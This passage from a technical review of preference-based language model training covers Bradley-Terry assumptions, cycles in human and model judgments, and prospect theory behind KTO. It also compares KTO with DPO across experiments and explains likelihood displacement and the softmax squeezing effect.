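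A few cycles in a dataset do not refute the Bradley-Terry model. *A Bayesian Mallows approach to non-transitive pair comparison data* (2017) points out that choices following this model often form cycles when scores are close. With one label per pair, three equally good responses form a cycle 25% of the time, and three responses with scores spaced one point apart do so 13% of the time.

Most recent measurements are of language models acting as judges, which now label much of the data for DPO. *Pairwise or Pointwise* (2025) found intransitive choices in 10.8% of cases with Llama-3-8B as the judge, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found them in 2% of cases for a set of labels from GPT-4o. Judges whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model could easily produce rates this low. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that, among 20 models, the more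 capable ones had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67), although excluding models that strongly favored either the first or the second option shown weakened the relationship.

Most of the human evidence comes from choices between lotteries. The psychologist Amos Tversky reported in 1969 that some people choose among them in cycles, but *Risky decision making* notes that later attempts did not replicate his pattern. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober showed that data from many studies designed to produce cycles are consistent with preferences that are always transitive but vary between occasions. However, Ranyard and Taylor reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many individuals predictably violate weak stochastic transitivity.

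Both findings can be true. A person whose ranking kept shifting between Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's in the earlier majority-cycle example would be consistent at every moment, but their choices over time would form the same cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains cycles in language models' choices in the same way, though the cause of a cycle makes no difference to DPO.

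It is much less clear how often people choose in cycles among chatbot responses. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, assembled 1.3 million human preferences between long answers, but they tested transitivity only in language-model judges. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built a test set of cycles by changing the criterion between comparisons: one response beats a second on honesty, the second beats a third on helpfulness, and the third beats the first on honesty. This shows how a cycle could arise, but not that any person actually chose that way.

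Existing datasets are also poorly suited to testing whether people's choices are transitive. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, stresses that failing to detect violations is not evidence of transitivity, and proposes a test that assumes violations until the data rule them out. Toyoda simulated the test with 100 to 900 comparisons of every pair, whereas MultiPref has four. Even a low rate of cycles would not prove that people have stable rankings, because some random ways of choosing among three options also produce transitive choices with fairly high probability (Rubinstein and Segal, 2012).

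### Strength of preference and response time

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so response times could restore some of what a binary label leaves out. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decision-making in psychology. Evidence builds up at a rate equal to the difference in reward, $\Delta$, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a boundary at ½ for one response or −½ for the other. The probability of choosing the first response and the average decision time are then

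$$P = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{\tanh(\Delta/2)}{2\Delta}.$$

The choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but the decision times contain extra information. The better response wins 99.3% of the time when the difference is five points and practically always when it is ten, so telling these cases apart from choices alone would take hundreds of labels. However, the average decision takes twice as long with a five-point difference as with a ten-point one.

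Real annotators are less tidy. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, trained reward models on MultiPref, whose annotators included 227 crowdworkers, using several measures of preference strength. Each model learned which response won and also which preferences were stronger. They compared the results with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models:

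| Measure of strength | Result on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | 3.0 points better |
| Annotator's own statement that the preference was clear or slight | 0.6 points better, not statistically significant |
| Response time, compared within each annotator | No useful signal |

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that response time failed because annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, which lengthened the recorded times. In simulations with artificial response times, their method matched the ordinary model with 61% to 83% of the data, but those times were designed to reflect preference strength. Agreement is a more convincing signal because it came from real judgments. With it, the reward model matched the ordinary one's final score using about 30% fewer pairs, but this still isn't cheap because measuring agreement requires several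 labels per pair.

### Judging outcomes or decisions

A score can fit people's choices only if it measures what they are judging. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, used a simple game to compare two accounts of what people judge. In the game, a delivery van moves around a grid, losing a little money with most moves, gaining $50 at its destination and losing $50 if it hits a sheep. Fifty people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk learned the rules, played the game and then compared pairs of short clips of the van, giving 1,812 usable preferences.

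The usual assumption is that people judge a clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards collected during it. The alternative is that they judge it by regret, the amount by which the agent's decisions fall short of the best possible ones. Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two cars, one speeding toward a wall and the other scraping the wall as it escapes a crash. The first has the higher partial return because it hasn't hit anything yet, but the second has the lower regret.

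Regret predicted the choices better than partial return, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving the recorded choice a typical probability of 57%, 54% and 50%, so neither model predicted individual choices well. Rewards learned under the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when there were few preferences to learn from, though with enough data both models led to good driving.

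Both accounts use the same logistic formula as Bradley-Terry, so the experiment tested what the scores measure, not the shape of the choice rule. It also has little relevance to ordinary chatbot data. As Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) explain in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, most training of language models treats a whole response as a single step, which largely removes the difference between the accounts. The difference could matter in longer conversations, where a clarifying question, for example, achieves nothing by itself but can lead to a much better answer.

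#### Training people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit the assumed model, again using the delivery game. Showing subjects each clip's regret or partial return brought their choices closer to the corresponding model. So did teaching them to calculate these quantities, in an experiment with ten people per group. When subjects learned the method in one game and then judged clips from another, the training carried over for partial return but not for regret, perhaps because regret was harder to calculate and the subjects were tired. Changing only the wording of the question helped in some settings.

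In one study relevant to the criticism of likelihood, teaching people to judge by partial return made the partial return model predict their choices better, but the rewards learned from those choices performed comparatively poorly. A proof by Knox and colleagues suggests a possible reason. For example, a person might choose between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A judge who compares outcomes without error ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the labels cannot show which action is better. More consistent choices are easier to predict, but they can contain less information about how much better one outcome is than another.

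### Whether choices reveal values

Even labels that fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly could be a poor guide to what people value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects to treating preferences as fundamental, whether as what makes up people's values, the way to learn about those values, or the standard an AI system should meet. In the example of the student's email, an annotator might choose a reply with a convincing invented excuse because it would probably work, while believing that students should not lie to their professors. The label would not record that belief. Conversely, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes override their own judgments when they think their answers will train a system, because they want to teach it certain norms.

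Developers can answer that they use choices only as evidence about values. People also have to write the alternatives, such as principles or lists of criteria, and judge whether a response satisfies them. If instructions can change what people judge, as the delivery experiments suggest, developers could ask annotators which response they would endorse on reflection instead of which one they like.

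This answers the claim that preference-based training must equate values with preferences well, but it is less effective against the objection that choices are a poor way to learn about values. MultiPref's annotators also judged which response was more helpful, truthful and harmless, and gave reasons for their choices, but DPO and ordinary reward models don't use these judgments or reasons.

### Which departures apply to language-model responses

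| Departure from a single shared score with random error | People judging language-model responses | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences in taste | Strong opposing preferences, with plausible causes, but no repeated judgments by the same person | None needed |
| Ties | Annotators use the option when they have it | Training experiments with ties chosen by automatic scores |
| Cycles | No reliable rate | Lotteries and language-model judges |
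| Judging decisions instead of outcomes | Not tested | The delivery game |

The table omits strength of preference because binary labels lose that information even when people choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The evidence that people's tastes differ is strong enough to justify methods that account for disagreement. The case for using Nash learning to address cycles in preferences is weaker because it still depends on evidence from other tasks and other judges.

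## Prospect theory and the KTO experiments

Critics who want training to maximize what people value need an account of how people value things. Ethayarajh and colleagues took theirs from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to explain how people choose between gambles. Ethayarajh's group named its method Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) after them.

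### How people value gains and losses

Suppose a coin toss would win a person 100 dollars or lose them 100 dollars. The average outcome is zero, but most people would refuse the bet. Prospect theory explains the refusal with a value function, which measures each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point $z_0$. In the version that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, the values are

$$v(\text{gain of } g) = g^{\alpha}, \qquad v(\text{loss of } l) = -\lambda\, l^{\alpha}.$$

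The reference point is usually what the person already has or expects. A worker who expected a $1,000 bonus and gets $600 therefore experiences a loss, even though they have more money than before.

Tversky and Kahneman estimated the constants by asking people what certain amount they would accept in place of a gamble. The answers varied, but the median exponent $\alpha$ was 0.88 and the median loss coefficient $\lambda$ was 2.25. An exponent below 1 means diminishing sensitivity, so winning 200 dollars is worth only 1.84 times as much as winning 100. The loss coefficient represents loss aversion, since a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. In the coin toss, winning has a value of 57.5 and losing −129.5, for an average of −36. The prize would have to be about 251 dollars for the bet to be worth taking.

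In prospect theory, people also distort probabilities. KTO omits this distortion because readers never see the full range of responses a model might write.

### The KTO loss

KTO learns from single responses labeled desirable or undesirable, so it does not need pairs. The log-ratio $h_\pi(x,y)$ takes the place of the money, and the value of a response is

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(h_\pi(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - h_\pi(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable.} \end{cases}$$

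The loss is the average of $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$, where $\lambda_y$ is whichever weight applies. Minimizing it maximizes the average value.

KTO replaces the power curve with the logistic function $\sigma$ because the power curve made training numerically unstable. Both curves are S-shaped and flatten for large gains and losses. Beta sets how quickly the logistic curve flattens, and in practice it also limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, as it does in DPO. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, both 1 by default, replace the loss coefficient.

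The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which equals the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses. A desirable response therefore counts as a gain only if training has raised its probability by more than that average. Calculating $z_0$ exactly would require sampling from the policy, which is slow. KTO instead matches each prompt in a small batch with a response to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. KTO does not backpropagate through this estimate.

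In the earlier example of the student's email, the preferred reply had a log-ratio of +3 and the rejected one had −2. With a beta of 0.1 and a reference point of 1, the two KTO losses are 0.450 and 0.426, or 0.876 in total. Log-ratios of −4 and −9 give the same DPO loss, but their KTO losses total 0.891. KTO therefore only slightly penalizes the fall in the preferred reply's probability.

A larger difference is which examples affect training most. For a pair with a margin of −5, DPO's gradient weight is 99% of its maximum. KTO's gradient weight is highest at the reference point and falls in both directions, so a desirable response whose scaled reward is 5 below the reference point gets less than 3% of the maximum. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this protects KTO from mislabeled examples, but they acknowledge that KTO may also fail to learn from examples that are correct but difficult.

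### DPO as a human-aware loss

Ethayarajh and colleagues also define a family of "human-aware losses", and DPO belongs to it. A loss is in the family if, apart from a constant, it is an average over the data of terms with the form

$$a_{x,y}\; v\Big(r_\theta(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim Q}\big[r_\theta(x,y')\big]\Big).$$

Here $r_\theta$ is a multiple of the log-ratio, $v$ is a nondecreasing function, $a_{x,y}$ is a nonzero weight, and $Q$ is the distribution of responses that sets the reference point. The DPO loss is the special case where $r_\theta$ is the implicit reward, $Q$ puts all its probability on the rejected response, $v(z) = \log\sigma(z)$, and $a_{x,y} = -1$.

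This makes the contrast between likelihood and utility less sharp. The log-likelihood that DPO maximizes is itself an average value, with the rejected response as the reference point. DPO's curve is also loss-averse. Rising one unit above the reference point adds 0.38 to the value, while falling one unit below it subtracts 0.62. Under KTO's default weights, both changes are 0.23. DPO's curve departs from prospect theory for losses, where it approaches a straight line instead of flattening. The criticism of DPO then narrows to the claim that its implied model of human value may have the wrong curve and the wrong reference point.

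Membership in the family is weak evidence that a loss will work well. The function $v$ only has to avoid decreasing, so it can be a straight line, and the standard PPO loss is a member. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared two members, DPO and an offline version of PPO, with two methods outside the family. The members did as well or better at every model size, but the difference was significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters. With two methods on each side, many other differences could explain the result. The offline PPO baseline used a reward of +1 for every preferred response and −1 for every rejected one, with no reward model, and still matched DPO on every model except the largest.

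*Unified Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that KTO with equal weights has the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO. That cannot hold when labels conflict because, at least in the earlier two-response setting, KTO keeps moving towards the majority's choice after DPO has stopped. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that favouring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness. If a population stays split 60–40, KTO serves the minority even less well than DPO does.

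### What the likelihood cannot identify

Theorem 4.2 in the current version of the KTO paper formalizes the objection to likelihood. It assumes a logistic value function and a reference point that stays fixed when every score for a prompt changes by the same amount. Under these assumptions, for any reward function there is another that implies the same Bradley-Terry choice probabilities and the same best policy but a different distribution of values. The likelihood of preferences alone therefore does not identify prospect-theoretic value.

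The proof adds a constant to the scores. Suppose two responses score 1 and 0, the reference point is 0, and beta is 1. Their values are then 0.73 and 0.50. Adding 3 to both scores raises the values to 0.98 and 0.95, but people still choose the first response 73% of the time.

This result depends on the reference point staying fixed. If the reference point also rises by three points, the values return to 0.73 and 0.50. In the definition of a human-aware loss, the reference point is an average of rewards, so it would rise with them. KTO's own values cannot shift this way either, because they depend on log-ratios, and adding the same positive amount to every response's log-ratio would make the probabilities sum to more than 1.

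The theorem is therefore more relevant to readers than to KTO's training objective. A student used to a poor chatbot might be delighted when a new one improves every reply, because the student's expectations come from the old one. A fixed reference point is plausible at first, but less so after a few weeks, when the student may expect the better replies and the reference point will have risen.

Even with a fixed reference point, the overall level of value does not change which response to a single prompt is best, because the value function is increasing. The level matters when a model has to trade quality on one prompt against quality on another. A developer with limited capacity would rather improve answers that people find useless than answers they already like, but preference pairs do not distinguish the two. Reward models fitted to the same pairs have this problem too.

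Labels on single responses could supply the missing information, since a person can mark both responses to a prompt as undesirable. But the main KTO experiments used converted preference pairs, with every preferred response labeled desirable and every rejected one undesirable. In this data, a person who found both responses useless would still appear to have approved of one. The experiments therefore test a different loss on essentially the same information. This makes the comparison with DPO fairer, but it does not test the strongest argument for KTO's type of feedback.

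### The original experiments

The broadest comparison used four Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and three Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained them on a mixture of three preference datasets. GPT-4 then compared each model's responses with the ones developers would otherwise have used as fine-tuning examples.

KTO and DPO did about equally well on models that had first been through supervised fine-tuning on good answers. Without this fine-tuning, KTO did better on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, while the Pythia models showed no significant difference. Llama models trained with DPO alone wrote much longer responses and tended to ramble or invent entire conversations. The larger Llama models trained with KTO alone did about as well as those that had also been through supervised fine-tuning.

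KTO had a larger lead in a second experiment, in which a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B was trained for one pass through UltraFeedback. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks. It includes versions of KTO that each change one part of the method.

| Training | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
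| Starting model | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO, no reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO, DPO's curve ($\log\sigma$) | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO, straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO, undesirable responses weighted double | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO, desirable responses weighted double | 43.0 | 45.3 |

KTO also had a higher win rate than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 (12.5% compared with 7.8%), but it scored lower on TydiQA, a test of multilingual question answering (31.2 compared with 36.5).

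All the GSM8K scores in this experiment are multiples of half a point, which suggests that the test used 200 problems. If so, KTO beat DPO by 27 problems, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance. Removing the reference point lowered the score by only eight problems.

#### Unpaired and unbalanced data

Ethayarajh and colleagues ran two tests of whether KTO benefits from having its labels derived from preference pairs. In the first, they discarded up to 90% of the desirable responses before training Llama-7B, so most undesirable responses no longer had a preferred counterpart. To compensate, they gave each remaining desirable response 13.33 times the weight of an undesirable one. KTO still outperformed DPO trained on the full data.

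In the second test, the researchers used KTO to train Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written and ranked by volunteers. They kept only one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the training data. KTO won 63.1% of comparisons with the fine-tuning examples, and DPO, trained on all the pairs, won 60.0%. This shows that KTO can do without pairs, but not that it beats DPO, because each figure has a margin of error of about 3.6 points.

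These results show KTO's clearest practical advantage. A company that collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can train on them directly, whereas DPO would need a preference between two responses to the same prompt.

#### The human evaluation

Appendix D of the KTO paper contains the only comparison that used human judges. Workers at an annotation company saw a response from a Mistral-7B model trained with KTO or DPO next to the example from OpenAssistant, and picked the more appropriate one. After they skipped questions that needed special expertise, 214 comparisons remained for each method. The KTO model's responses beat the OpenAssistant examples 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's 62.1%, a significant difference. When GPT-4 judged, the win rates were 65.2% and 60.0%, and the difference was not significant.

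Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that Theorem 4.2 may help explain why the gap was wider with human judges. The result fits the idea that KTO comes closer to what people value, but it comes from one small test on one dataset, which showed which responses people preferred but not why. GPT-4 agreed with the workers on only about two-thirds of the individual comparisons, so GPT-4 and the workers may have differed in other ways.

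### How much the psychology explains

The best evidence for the psychological explanation comes from Ethayarajh and colleagues, who replaced KTO's S-shaped curve with the one DPO uses. KTO's lead over DPO nearly disappeared, so the curve seems to explain most of the difference in that experiment, more than the reference point or the use of single responses.

The curve may help for reasons unrelated to psychology, though. It limits the influence of badly fitted examples, which is useful when some labels are wrong. A statistician might choose a bounded loss for the same purpose without relying on prospect theory.

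Default KTO does not include loss aversion, the best-known part of prospect theory, and adding it did not help in the experiments. Doubling the weight on undesirable responses, which brings the ratio close to the human median of 2.25, lowered the BBH score from 52.6 to 30.5. When the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples are equal, the KTO paper recommends weighting desirable responses between 1 and 1.5 times as heavily as undesirable ones, which favors gains. It suggests weighting undesirable responses more heavily for tasks such as preventing toxic responses, where avoiding harm matters more. The parallel with human loss aversion is also inexact, because KTO assigns weights by label, so a desirable response keeps the same weight whether it is currently a gain or a loss relative to the reference point.

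If a developer first fine-tunes the model on the same responses that KTO will treat as desirable, the estimate of the reference point $z_0$ quickly approaches zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that developers can then set it to zero to save computation.

A deeper problem is that KTO treats as an outcome something readers never perceive. In a gamble, people know how much money they have won or lost. KTO instead uses the log-ratio, which measures how much training has changed a response's probability. Ethayarajh and colleagues can justify the log-ratio as a reward using the same derivation as DPO, but that derivation does not show that people's satisfaction follows an S-shaped curve in log-ratios. They concede that the value function for monetary gambles is "almost certainly different" from how people judge text.

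*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2024) applied KTO to image generation. It also compared three curves by training small models on generated two-dimensional points labeled desirable or undesirable. With a concave curve like DPO's, the model avoided the undesirable region so strongly that it also missed the desirable one. With a convex curve, it allowed too many undesirable points. The S-shaped curve gave the best balance between the two. This supports using the S-shaped curve for training, although no person judged the points.

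Li and colleagues then trained the image generator Stable Diffusion with the S-shaped curve. In a study that collected 300 responses across several comparisons, people preferred its images to those of a DPO-trained version 69% of the time. Training drew 80% of its examples from the desirable images, although these made up only about a quarter of the data, so the successful method again emphasized gains. Li and colleagues describe the choice of utility function as an open question.

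### Independent comparisons

Unless stated otherwise, the original experiments ran every method at DPO's default learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO usually works best at 2 to 10 times DPO's optimal rate, and they recommend $5\times10^{-6}$ for KTO, compared with DPO's default of $5\times10^{-7}$. This suggests that the setup put KTO at a disadvantage. But DPO's default may not have been its best setting on these models either, and DPO barely improved the starting model in the UltraFeedback experiment.

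Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) tuned each method's settings separately in *SimPO*. They were testing a method of their own, so they had no obvious stake in whether KTO or DPO did better. They started from two Mistral and two Llama 3 models. The "base" models had only supervised fine-tuning on public data, and the "instruct" models were the developers' finished chatbots. The AlpacaEval 2 columns show length-corrected win rates, and all figures are percentages.

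| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | AlpacaEval 2: KTO | GSM8K: before | GSM8K: DPO | GSM8K: KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | 15.1 | 13.1 | 28.1 | 21.8 | 38.5 |
| Mistral instruct | 26.8 | 24.5 | 40.5 | 40.3 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3 base | 18.2 | 14.2 | 46.3 | 38.7 | 39.0 |
| Llama 3 instruct | 40.3 | 33.1 | 68.7 | 49.8 | 57.0 |

KTO did not keep its lead in chat. DPO had the higher win rate for all four models, and it scored higher for three of the four on Arena-Hard, a harder chat benchmark. The reversal is clearest for the Mistral base model, because its training closely resembles the UltraFeedback experiment in the KTO paper. In the KTO paper's experiment, DPO raised the uncorrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 6.4% to 7.8%, and KTO raised it to 12.5%. In the experiment by Meng and colleagues, DPO raised it from 6.2% to 12.5%, and KTO raised it to only 9.1%. Much of KTO's original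 lead may therefore have come from poorly tuned DPO.

The math results are more favorable to KTO. On the Mistral base model, it led DPO by 16.7 points, compared with 13.5 points in the original experiment. But on Llama 3 instruct, both methods made the model worse at math, and KTO led only because its scores fell less. On Llama 3 base, the two methods were almost level.

This comparison may also have been unfair to KTO. Meng and colleagues searched learning rates only up to $10^{-6}$, a fifth of the rate that the KTO paper recommends. They also used a different optimizer from the original experiments, and their batches were four times as large, so training took fewer steps.

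More recent comparisons found no consistent winner. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on pairs of their own answers to GSM8K problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, KTO scored 50.5% and DPO 49.8%, with five runs per method. The spread between runs is consistent with anything from a 2.5-point lead for DPO to a 3.9-point lead for KTO, which rules out a gap of 13.5 points in this setting but not a modest advantage. At 7 billion parameters, DPO led 83.9% to 80.2%. All methods used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which again may have held KTO back.

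Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, found that whether KTO or DPO does better can depend on the earlier fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and then had it summarize news articles. When the earlier fine-tuning used only Reddit posts, KTO won 51.1% of comparisons with human-written news summaries, and DPO won 38.3%. When it also included news articles, DPO won 68.5% and KTO 55.4%. On engineering questions, DPO led by three points on Llama, while KTO led by about the same amount on OLMo-3-7B.

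Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves expect DPO to do better when preferences contain little noise and few contradictions, because KTO may then ignore difficult examples that are worth learning. *PORT* (2024) offers a useful test because its preference pairs set correct reasoning against versions with corrupted digits, so it is fairly clear which response is better. When each method was tuned separately, DPO scored higher on GSM8K, as predicted, with 58.9% against KTO's 54.6%.

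The other half of the prediction, that KTO should outperform DPO on noisy data, has weaker support. Ethayarajh and colleagues cite noise and contradictions to explain KTO's success on UltraFeedback, but DPO did better than KTO at chat when Meng and colleagues trained both base models on that dataset. The studies also differ in models, tasks and settings, so they cannot isolate the effect of noise. A cleaner test would add known proportions of wrong labels to a single dataset and tune both methods at each noise level.

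## Measurements of what DPO does to a model's probabilities

To see how DPO changes a model, researchers record the probabilities of particular responses during training. Several groups found that the preferred responses became less likely, which the loss permits as long as the log-probabilities of the rejected responses fall even more.

### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, looked for the cause in the simplest setting they could construct. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to use a single token to agree or disagree with it. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred answers and then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs.

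| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | "No" after a space, but also forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% to 44% | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

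Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the probability lost by the preferred response goes to responses that are as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. For example, a shift from "Yes" to "yes" is benign, but it is catastrophic if a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" starts saying "Yes". This catastrophic shift also occurred with IPO, and in models that had skipped fine-tuning before preference training.

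They found that the cause is similarity between the two responses. A language model represents the text so far as a vector, called a hidden embedding, and has another vector for each token. A token's score is the inner product of its vector and the hidden embedding, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A DPO update moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's.

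Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, one for how negative a word is and one for how emphatic. "No" is (2, 0), "Never" is (3, 1) and "Yes" is (−2, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, −1), and a step in that direction changes the scores of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by −2, −4 and +2. If their probabilities were 85%, 10% and 5% before the step, they are 24%, 0.4% and 76% after it. The margin of "No" over "Never" has grown, as DPO requires. But "Never" differs from "No" partly by being more negative, so moving away from it made the model more likely to answer "Yes". Training also adjusts the tokens' own vectors, which raises the preferred token's score, so displacement occurs only when the effect of the step is stronger than this increase.

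For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H^+$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings along the preferred response and $H^-$ the sum along the rejected one, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2 .$$

A higher score means the model represents the two responses in a pair more similarly. The measure was tested by training models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The edit distance between the two responses did not predict displacement.

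#### The refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues then used DPO to train two chatbots to refuse unsafe requests more often. The training prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and each chatbot wrote two responses to every prompt. A judge model marked refusals as better than other responses, and a reward model chose the winner when both or neither were refusals.

Training was meant to make the models refuse more often, but they refused less. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates fell by similar amounts on test prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the pairs resembled "No" and "Never", and training moved probability from refusing to complying.

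Razin and colleagues prevented the drop by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more. However, the filter has to discard most of the pairs, because refusal rates fell again when the researchers kept more than about 15% of them.

This result complicates the criticism of fixed data. The chatbots had written both responses themselves just before training, so the pairs were about as close to on-policy as a fixed dataset can be. Tang and colleagues also found that preferred responses lose probability in online training. The refusal experiment did not include RLHF, but an accurate reward model would have given low scores to a policy that started to comply.

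### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, traced some of the lost probability to the softmax function. When training reduces a token's probability, it lowers that token's score and raises the score of each remaining token in proportion to the remaining token's current probability, so the most likely of them gains most. The table shows one such step, of size 1, for a choice among four tokens.

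| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70.8% | 45.4% |
| B | 25% | 20.8% | 36.2% |
| C | 10% | 7.2% | 12.5% |
| D | 5% | 1.3% | 5.9% |

Lowering the probability of token D, which was already unlikely, frees less than 4 percentage points, but token A gains almost 11. The rest of A's gain comes from B and C, which training did not target. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. If training lowers the probability of A, the likely token, instead of D, the freed probability spreads over all the other tokens.

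DPO pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down. The side effects of the two pushes cancel at the first token where the responses differ. After that token, each response continues from different text, so the downward push acts alone on what the model would write after the rejected text. Its effect also spreads to similar contexts.

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen models with up to 2.8 billion parameters using DPO and tracked the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, and unrelated text. Nearly all of these probabilities fell. The exception was a sequence made of the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred response, whose log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. A model that concentrates probability on its most likely tokens in this way may start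 to repeat itself.

The effect is strongest when the rejected response was unlikely to begin with, as it often is if another model wrote it. This is a specific way in which off-policy data could cause harm. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned a model on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones would no longer be unlikely. Before DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons with one fine-tuned only on preferred responses. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. The result fits the explanation, although the model had also learned from twice as many responses.

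In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) saw a similar pattern in a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the preference data. The preferred responses first gained probability and then lost it to the two unseen ones. The shift was mild when the preferred and rejected responses both started at 12% probability, which imitates on-policy data, and stronger when they started at 2%.

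Their explanation is that the gradient for the rejected response grows without limit as its probability approaches zero, while the gradient for the preferred response vanishes. This is true of gradients with respect to probabilities, but the two gradients with respect to log-probabilities are always equal and opposite. The imbalance must therefore also depend on how the network turns its parameters into probabilities, as it does in Ren and Sutherland's account.

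Any method that pushes down the probability of responses through a softmax can cause squeezing, not just DPO. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to Group Relative Policy Optimization, an on-policy reinforcement learning method, and defines a score for finding harmful tokens before an update.

### How often the preferred response becomes more likely

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), Chen, Malladi and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. This is a stricter test than comparing implicit rewards, which measure only how probabilities have changed from the reference model.

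Most of the trained models tested had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common preference datasets. On one of these, AlpacaFarm, four 7-billion-parameter chatbots scored between 40% and 42%, worse than guessing. Length explains part of this, since preferred responses are usually longer and therefore less probable. With probabilities adjusted for length, the scores were 53% or 54%. The two chatbots trained with DPO did no better or worse than the two trained with RLHF.

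Chen and colleagues also calculated the accuracy that perfect optimization would achieve, using the same odds formula as the KTO threshold. For typical values of beta, it was between 93% and 99% without the length adjustment. This is too strict a standard for the chatbots, because it assumes that their developers trained them on these particular pairs. It also treats a unanimous vote by a few annotators as near certainty, which lets the ideal policy overturn almost any ranking.

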